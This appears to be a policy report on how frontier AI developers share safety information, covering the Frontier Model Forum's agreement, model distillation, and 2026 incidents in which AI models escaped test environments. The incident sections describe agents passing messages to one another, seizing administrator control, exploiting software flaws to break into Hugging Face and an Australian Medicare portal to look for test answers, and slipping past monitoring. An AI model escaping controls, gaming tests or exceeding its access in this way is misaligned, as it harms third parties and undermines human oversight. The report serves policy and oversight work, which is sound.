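Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the summer of 2023, leading AI companies also promised the White House they would set up or join a body for sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which examined whether companies kept those promises, argues that such a body must restrict who joins and what members do with the information.

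The Forum began with material that Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing, so the two companies gave up little by sharing it. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it arranged briefings for researchers at other member firms on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people who misuse its models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

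Experts and lawyers from the member firms then spent about a year defining what the firms would share and working out legal protections. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, called the result a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". Joining the Forum is therefore formally separate from joining the sharing agreement, but all six members have signed. Any of them may have found it awkward to refuse, as may the European payment firms that already sat on the central bank's board.

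### What members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is responsible and how they do it
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

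It is unclear how well this list covers a company's own failures. After Developer A's model broke into the hosting company, for example, A could describe the model's hacking ability and autonomy as capabilities of concern. But the other developers most need to know about the faulty setting, which is a flaw in A's network rather than its model. The setting might count as a vulnerability because it made the model less safe, but all the published examples of vulnerabilities involve someone attacking a model or trying to get around its safeguards.

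The agreement would cover a model that lies to its testers only if the lying counts as a flaw that compromises "intended functionality". That reading is reasonable, and it would let A share a report that probably falls outside the 2015 Act. But the public list seems to have been written with attackers and dangerous abilities in mind. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses but does not list near misses among the things its own members share. Adding a line to the agreement about failures in a member's own testing would remove the doubt, unless the unpublished text already has one.

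### What recipients may do with it

The Frontier Model Forum's published rules mainly limit what a report may cover and how it may be used, whereas the Traffic Light Protocol limits who may read it. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. The examples below suppose that Developer A has reported a jailbreak that makes its model write malicious software.

| Permitted use | What Developer B could do with the report |
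|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who use the jailbreak |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses the jailbreak on its model |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen the filters that block such requests |
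| Safety research | Study why the technique works |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal safety policies |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that try the technique |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the same weakness |

Together, these overlapping uses allow almost any defensive work. They leave out making a model more capable, planning a product and winning a rival's customers. On commercial use, the agreement improves on FIRST's policy standard and is more detailed than the banks' rule.

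The limits would be hard to enforce for some reports. If A explains that a training method made its model much better at finding software flaws, B's engineers cannot forget this when they go back to product work. The Forum says it brings together the teams that build safeguards, which should help, but it does not say whether those people also work on products. An online comment broadly friendly to the Forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says outsiders cannot tell how the agreement will be enforced, "if at all".

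### Whether contributors can choose their audience

The public documents do not show whether members have graded consent.

| Choice | What the Forum has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Only member firms may take part | Whether A can send a report to B and D alone |
| Attribution | Nothing | Whether A can withhold its name, and who would still know it |
| Permitted use | The same nine uses for every report | Whether A can set tighter limits |
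| Onward transfer | Sharing stays among members, though the Forum wants to explore sharing with governments | Whether A could stop its own report from going to a government |

In November 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* also found "very few public details" about how members share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses but nothing about what choices a contributor has.

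The members have at least discussed who should see which information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those anyone may see, those only trusted experts may see, and those a company should keep to itself. The type of information, not the contributor, determines the tier. Still, the proposal shows that six competitors could discuss different audiences for different material without much difficulty.

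In a pool this small, a choice of audience would protect A better than anonymity.

### The legal and technical design

The Forum says it has built a legal and technical system for confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The narrow subject matter probably helps with antitrust compliance, because prices and release dates do not obviously fit any of the three categories. The limits on how developers may use the information presumably also give trade secrets some protection.

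The text of the agreement is private, so outsiders do not know where the reports are stored, whether the Forum's staff check them for commercial secrets before rivals see them, what happens to a firm that breaks the rules, or whether a firm that leaves must delete what it received. FS-ISAC and CIISI-EU both publish their rules on several of these points, so a company's lawyers can read them before it approaches either body. The Forum could also publish its rules without revealing any jailbreaks.

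Some legal doubts remain. More than a year after the firms signed, Meserole asked for guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to a government agency might become public. The Forum's lawyers may have made the current exchanges legally safe by excluding doubtful material, in which case the firms are sharing less than they would if the law were clearer.

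The member firms also control the Forum. Its board has six people, one from each company, most of them in policy or governance jobs. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This revenue had to cover all the Forum's work, not only the sharing channel.

### Results without numbers

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

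These claims are plausible, and collections of jailbreaks would be useful for developers to share. But the Forum has not published how many items members shared, how often they shared them, how many of the six members contributed, or what any firm changed as a result. The page on information sharing in its annual report has no figures, and its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no later report on the channel. The published account is equally consistent with six regular contributors and with one very active member whose items the other five only read.

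Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI should focus on "signal rather than volume", and the record of Automated Indicator Sharing supports him. A low count of items shared would not mean that the Forum had failed. It would be more informative to know how many firms contributed, how long they usually took to share a flaw after finding it, and how many fixes followed. Publishing these figures as totals would not expose anyone.

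A newer Frontier Model Forum project could make such figures easier to compile. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for scoring jailbreaks that help with hacking. Assessors consider how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. If the ratings prove consistent, the Forum could report how many serious jailbreaks members shared each year without describing any of them. The announcement does not say whether the framework grew out of the sharing agreement.

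### Distillation: rivals against a common outsider

The best independent evidence that members use the channel concerns distillation. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. The story relied on unnamed sources. A longer version, The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), added that OpenAI had confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

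Some accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the firms as having "announced" a plan to detect the copying and report on it publicly. Bloomberg's story describes private sharing that only one company would discuss. It also names three of the six members, which might mean that contributors can choose a smaller audience, or only that Bloomberg's sources mentioned three.

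Developers have good reason to share information about attempts to copy their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copiers often want a model's reasoning as well as its answers. They may ask it to solve a hard science problem step by step, criticise a draft chain of reasoning, or explain how it would grade another model's work. Ordinary customers make the same requests, so a single company may struggle to tell them from copiers. The evidence of copying is much stronger if three companies see the same pattern of questions from related accounts.

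Distillation fits the agreement fairly well. It can count as a threat when copiers break the rules to gain access, and as a vulnerability when they get around the measures that hide a model's reasoning. The Forum also argues that a copied model may keep dangerous abilities but lose its safety training, which brings distillation within the permitted uses. But legal doubts remain. FDD warns that sharing large amounts of user data, or information that companies use to set prices, could lead to antitrust trouble. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

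This is close to the banks' situation. The companies face the same outsider, and a report about the outsider does not embarrass the firm that sends it. They also have a lot of money at stake. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, US officials estimate the cost to American developers at billions of dollars in lost profit a year. The episode shows that fierce competitors will share information when doing so protects their revenue. It is much weaker evidence that Developer A would tell the others about a failure of its own.

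### Would reporting duties reduce sharing?

The Forum warns that firms will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing channel exposes them to reporting requirements. It offers no cases or data to support this. Its own channel cannot provide a comparison either, because the Forum says it has no role in compulsory reporting.

The warning makes most sense if sharing creates the duty to report, because Developer A could then avoid the duty by telling the pool nothing. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by tying the duty to the break-in itself. If A had to report every break-in by one of its models, whether or not it told anyone else, it would gain very little by keeping quiet around its rivals. It might even share more freely, because the authorities would already know.

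The American banks' campaign against the SEC's disclosure rule gives the Forum some support, as do the fears that companies described to the Justice Department. But these show only what firms fear or want, and nobody has shown that sharing fell after a reporting duty began. A European center such as CIISI-EU could check this by counting its members' voluntary reports before and after DORA's reporting duty took effect.

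Until someone does, the Forum's warning is a good reason to draft reporting laws carefully, but a poor reason to have none.

### Keeping failures inside the industry

Critics could object that the Forum lets developers keep bad news to themselves while appearing responsible. A company could tell five rivals about a serious failure, fix it, and never inform the public or a regulator. Leaving near misses to voluntary channels, as the Forum advises, would make this easier.

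The online comment makes nearly the same point in the Forum's favour. It suggests that legal and communications staff may let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers when they would not let them publish it, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. That would improve safety among the six, but it would also keep information from customers and governments precisely because it was embarrassing.

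Outside pressure may affect how open AI developers are. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, which draws on first-hand experience of reporting jailbreaks, notes that Anthropic's programme for outside researchers studying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is closed, while its programme for hacking risks is more open. The article attributes the difference to pressure rather than the size of the danger, because Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to one of its models over the model's hacking abilities. This example concerns one company's treatment of outside researchers, so it is not direct evidence about sharing with rivals. Public information about AI incidents is still poor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, concluded from its review of public data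 that "we don't know the prevalence of harms, serious incidents, or broader societal impacts".

The Forum can fairly answer part of this criticism. Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous, and sharing one privately does not remove any legal duty to report an incident. Many developers also brief the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately. But none of this explains the absence of basic statistics. The Forum's founding mandate was to build channels among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", but its main channel has so far served only companies. Publishing yearly totals, perhaps checked by an outside auditor, would address much of the criticism without revealing anything an attacker could use.

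### Firms outside the pool

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The last condition should discourage free riders, although the Forum does not say how much a member must contribute to stay.

Elon Musk's AI company is the most obvious American absentee. The company, then called xAI, signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026 that also provides for information sharing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements the same day. Musk's company later joined Nvidia and Microsoft, under the name SpaceXAI, in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 30 technology companies described in Digi.no's *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk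 dataangrep*. The alliance builds AI tools for cyber defence, so it does not replace a pool for sharing incidents.

Chinese developers are also outside the agreement, and the Forum's members are unlikely to admit companies they accuse of copying them. If a jailbreak works on both American and Chinese models, an American developer can warn its five partners privately but has no such channel to DeepSeek.

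In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it said it was working on this. More members would make anonymous reports harder to trace, but more rivals would also read each report, and the existing six agreed to share with companies they already knew. If contributors can choose who reads their reports, a nervous member could share its most sensitive ones with only the original group until it trusts the newcomers. Otherwise, it would have to withhold a report from everyone to keep it from a newcomer.

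## The AI breakouts of 2026: what developers disclosed, to whom and how fast

In the summer of 2026, four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these breakouts happened during tests of hacking ability. They were the developers' own failures, unlike the copying of models by outsiders, so they are a harder test of whether a reluctant firm shares information about incidents.

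| Incident | Date of event | Date discovered | Who was told first | Date made public | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's name; 21 July, with it | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September | The victim's government |
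| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | The affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | January | August | Not given | By 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Meta, in a statement to the press |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Not given | 18 September | The press |

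The table contains only incidents that became public, so it can show how firms behaved in these cases but not what share of all breakouts they disclosed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

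Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It told the police and went public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it knew an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI led its engineers to stolen Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its preliminary findings on 21 July.

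Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. The delay was nine days by OpenAI's own dates, but only the last day came after the alert, so the company was quick by that measure.

But OpenAI had missed earlier signals, which it described in a technical report in August. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, but the staff on call said the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, engineers found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They shut the service down, reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed testing on 7 July. The models then got out through a different flaw in the same software.

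The engineers' discovery on 5 July was close to the kind of near miss that a pool exists to share. Had OpenAI shared it then, any developer that ran the same software could have checked its own test network two weeks before OpenAI's public announcement. But confidentiality rules can only help a firm share a problem it has recognised, and the report concedes that the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages.

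### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI did recognise the problem but still took four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a Services Australia statistics portal and retrieved some files that were not public. Both organisations say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

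Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. At 2.42 am local time on 10 September, the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently did not notice the break-in for roughly the first 55 days, and it knew for the other 29 without telling the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief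 executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident.

The government caused some of the later delay, though the company could have telephoned instead of relying on email. Services Australia's staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

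The email disclosed more than OpenAI's first public account. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) found nothing in the public account to corroborate Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI had already told Services Australia in the private email that the model could "create and read back a small test file on the server". This is a small piece of evidence for graded consent, since the narrower audience got the fuller account. However, what a developer tells a government can become public. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident after a senator asked for them.

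### One contractor, several developers

Anthropic began looking for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it went public. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. In August the company found and disclosed a fourth case, from January.

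OpenAI's announcement therefore did what a sharing center's alert is supposed to do. After OpenAI described a failure, another developer checked its records and found three of its own. But the announcement was public, so customers, regulators and journalists could read it too.

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes a statement that blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside company that tests models. Although Anthropic's incidents also happened in an outside tester's environment, Anthropic had earlier said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

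Google did not publicly disclose three break-ins from May until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it about them in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had contacted the affected organisations. Google said it had not gone public because the episode was not an "example of model misalignment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). The test's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Google said the model stopped once it identified its mistake.

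That may be a fair description of the model's behaviour, but it is a poor reason for silence. Other developers needed to know that a test that should have been offline was connected to the internet, and the model's intent has little bearing on that.

Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini incident had also led to incidents with other developers' models, and said that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". If Google was among them, it had known for about seven weeks when it confirmed the break-ins. Anthropic's earliest cases in this group date from April, but it did not find them until July, so nobody could have sent an April warning that might have prevented Google's case in May.

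### Did any developer warn its competitors?

No public account appears to show OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google warning a competitor before disclosing an incident publicly, whether through the Frontier Model Forum or otherwise. Private sharing would leave no public trace, so this is only weak evidence that they gave no warning.

OpenAI had only two days between its alert and its announcement, which left little time for a separate warning. Anthropic had a week between suspending its tests and publishing, long enough to alert the other five members of the Forum, and it may have done so. It also publicly asked other developers to review their records, which suggests that it thought a private message was not enough or wanted to reach firms outside the Forum.

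On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI about how the break-in happened. If some of them worked for Forum members, the private channel had not yet given them enough detail. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report "for everyone" after completing its review, and it did so a month later.

Irregular gave the only private warning on record. An outside tester that works for several competing developers is well placed to give such warnings. It may see the same fault at each developer, it can describe the fault without saying where it first appeared, and its customers already trust it with sensitive access. But Irregular was reporting a problem in its own systems, so it had to tell its customers something. A tester might be slower to pass on a fault that a valuable customer wanted to keep secret. It would also not know about incidents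 on a developer's own network, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the law required

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. Three states have passed reporting laws, and the EU has its AI Act.

| Law | In effect | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident" |
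| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay | A "serious incident" |

California's definition is narrow. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or injury
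- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

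None of the known breakouts killed or injured anyone, and none is known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is the nearest fit for the Hugging Face case, in which the models got around OpenAI's controls. But they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, which a court might not consider deceiving the developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. The two laws that start in 2027 will shorten the deadline but won't lower the threshold.

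This comparison assumes that the definitions had covered these incidents, and it uses each firm's first known notice to anyone outside as a rough substitute for a report to the state. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of the alert, which would have met even the 72-hour limit. Anthropic notified its victims four days after it suspended testing, which would have met California's limit but probably not New York's or Illinois's. The Medicare notice came 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, too late for all three states. Google has given no date for contacting the affected companies, and it took about seven weeks to say anything publicly. A broader definition would have made the most difference in the Medicare case, and perhaps in Google's.

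Europe's definition of a serious incident is somewhat wider, covering death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. On a strict reading, the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind courts.

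A second difficulty is that these duties apply to models on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Developers do much of their hacking research on such models. The internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and because it was available to customers, the Commission has a better argument that the duty applied. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not.

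Specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may not be covered. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept more precise reporting terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the problem's resolution. The reports must include the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. Other developers would want much the same information, but under the code the reports go to the authorities.

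### The AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but that the Office had judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases.

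Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the step at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that she said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office had already sent a broader round of requests in August, weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Huxiu reports that Google and more than 30 other providers also received a request in that round.

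The October step was a request for information, an early stage of enforcement, though some coverage calls it an investigation. No finding against either company had followed by the end of November. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have had no duty to file. But if it reports one doubtful case and not another, it chooses which incidents the authorities learn about.

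### More than the law required

On a favourable reading, the developers went well beyond their legal duties. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Less than a year later, OpenAI published a long technical account of its worst incident, which disclosed that its own staff had decided to let the test continue. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings and enabled two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report. OpenAI also protected some identities, naming Hugging Face and JFrog in its account but calling another affected company "Organization 1".

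Anthropic went further in one respect by signing an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The company has also disclosed fairly trivial episodes. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes one in which a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

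OpenAI deserves less credit for disclosing its role in the Hugging Face break-in than the dates suggest, because it could choose how to tell the story but had little chance of keeping it quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and called the police. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have identified the company before long.

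Anthropic's disclosure is much better evidence of willingness to disclose. Two of its victims had noticed nothing, no law clearly required a report, and no journalist is known to have been asking. But OpenAI had just admitted to something worse, so Anthropic was less likely to look uniquely careless. Meta's statement, in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), openly made such a comparison, describing its model's break-in as similar to "previously reported instances with other companies".

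This fits Avin and colleagues' argument that a firm's reluctance to disclose depends on whether it trusts its rivals to disclose too. Once one developer had disclosed, the next had less to lose by doing the same. But Google stayed silent for weeks after three rivals had gone public, so their example was not enough to persuade every firm.

### Late and selective

Critics can conclude from the same record that voluntary disclosure failed. The companies decided what counted as an incident, whom to tell and when, and disclosure varied greatly by company. Google used a definition that excluded its own case. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the evidence but took four weeks to email Australia, although both break-ins came from OpenAI's own tests or training runs and the Australian one involved a government.

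Outsiders also found incidents that developers had not announced. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, traced attempted attacks on a US Education Department website to agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. It also told the Canadian government about attempted attacks on Canada's national archives in May and June, which apparently failed, but did not confidently attribute those to OpenAI.

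The criticism is strongest in the Medicare and Google cases, where the companies knew and waited. It is weaker for delays that came before discovery. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare break-in for its first eight weeks. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten such delays, and may even discourage firms from looking hard for incidents. Requiring firms to search their test records regularly would help more, and so might a pool through which members learned what to search for.

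Neither reading fits all four companies. Anthropic disclosed failures that it could probably have kept to itself, while Google kept quiet about failures that it could have explained fairly easily. Each already had most of the control that graded consent would offer, since no clear legal duty required it to disclose and the Forum gave it a private channel to five rivals. Anthropic chose the widest possible audience. Google told the affected companies, but it is not known whether it told its rivals. Control over the audience evidently does not determine whether a firm discloses a failure, though it may affect how much the firm says, as the Medicare email suggests.

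Disclosure also had drawbacks that other developers will have noticed. The AI Office's October questions concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published the most. Their incidents were also among the most serious, and Google's had been public for less than a month, so the questions were not simply a penalty for openness, but a cautious legal department might see them that way. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

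## Proposed AI pools: MITRE, the AI-ISAC, SAFE and SAFA

The Frontier Model Forum's channel serves six companies, and outsiders don't know whether they used it during the breakouts. Four other designs could include more companies or set firmer rules. Only the oldest, from the research nonprofit MITRE, was accepting reports when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

| Design | Who takes part | What it covers | Confidentiality | Must readers contribute? | Status in December 2026 |
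|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that submit an incident and that MITRE accepts | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems | MITRE anonymises every report | Yes, at least once | Launched in October 2024, with no public count of submissions |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies and US agencies, details undecided | Threats to AI security | Undecided | Undecided | No launch announced |
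| SAFE | Planned for organisations across the AI industry | Incidents and near misses | Confidential reports, published lessons | Apparently not | Proposed in August 2026, with no launch announced |
| SAFA | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Rules for reporting incidents, among other standards | Not published | Not published | Planned, with a launch hoped for by early 2027 |

### MITRE: one incident as the price of entry

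MITRE runs research centers for the US government. Since 2 October 2024, any organisation has been able to use MITRE's website to report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE (2024) promised to consider each organisation that submits a report for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* describes this as an exchange of information for membership.

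The older centers rarely require firms to contribute in order to get access. MITRE's rule stops a firm from joining only to read, but it does little to prevent later free riding, because a firm has no stated duty to submit a second incident. Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, told IT Brew that the form deliberately has few required fields. That should reduce the effort that put off members of the Swiss center, but it also lets a company gain access by submitting very little information. A firm that hasn't yet found an incident of its own has nothing to submit, although it may badly need the warnings.

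Liaghati also said that anonymity lets companies report without worrying about their reputations. This is believable for a hospital whose chatbot leaked records, since thousands of organisations could have sent the same report, but less so for a frontier developer, which is much easier to re-identify. MITRE has not described any way for the sender to limit a report to a smaller audience.

The launch statement names 16 collaborators on the wider project, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Verizon Business, CrowdStrike and the banks' center, FS-ISAC. Of the 16, only Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the others use AI or sell security, so a developer's report would reach many companies, but few that could recognise the problem in their own training runs. MITRE also describes the data as coming from "operational AI-enabled systems", so it is unclear whether a failure inside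 a developer's test network would qualify.

MITRE compares the scheme with two others it runs: the public list of known software flaws, and Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a database for finding hazards in aviation before they cause accidents. MITRE did not say which of the aviation rules it copied. The main feature the AI and aviation schemes seem to share is a neutral operator that collects reports from many organisations, looks for patterns and returns the results without handing one competitor's files to another.

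The comparison is encouraging, but aviation has some advantages. A confusing runway layout endangers every airline that lands there, so an airline has a direct interest in warning others. Airlines also operate a huge number of similar flights, which gives analysts many minor events to compare. An AI database starts with few reports, and the systems it covers change every few months.

Two years after the launch, no count of submissions or members appears to be public. The share of members that have submitted a second incident would be particularly useful, because a firm gets access by submitting one incident, and submitting another suggests that it is willing to contribute.

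### The AI-ISAC: a plan without a launch date

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It gave the job of creating the center to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CAISI, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

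Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave the latest direct account of the AI-ISAC's progress on 3 February 2026. He said a draft memo with "a couple of different options" was going through the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, the memo was still "pre-decisional", and officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. Nobody appears to have announced a decision since.

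That balance will affect who contributes. The center would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on what they found, so developers would first want to know whether they could tell their rivals something without also telling the agencies. FS-ISAC gives the government nothing unless the contributor agrees. The AI-ISAC's designers have not published a rule on this. Many developers already brief CAISI, which cannot fine them, so they may object to its presence less than banks would object to having their examiners present. But CAISI's opinion of a model can matter a great deal to the company that wants to release it.

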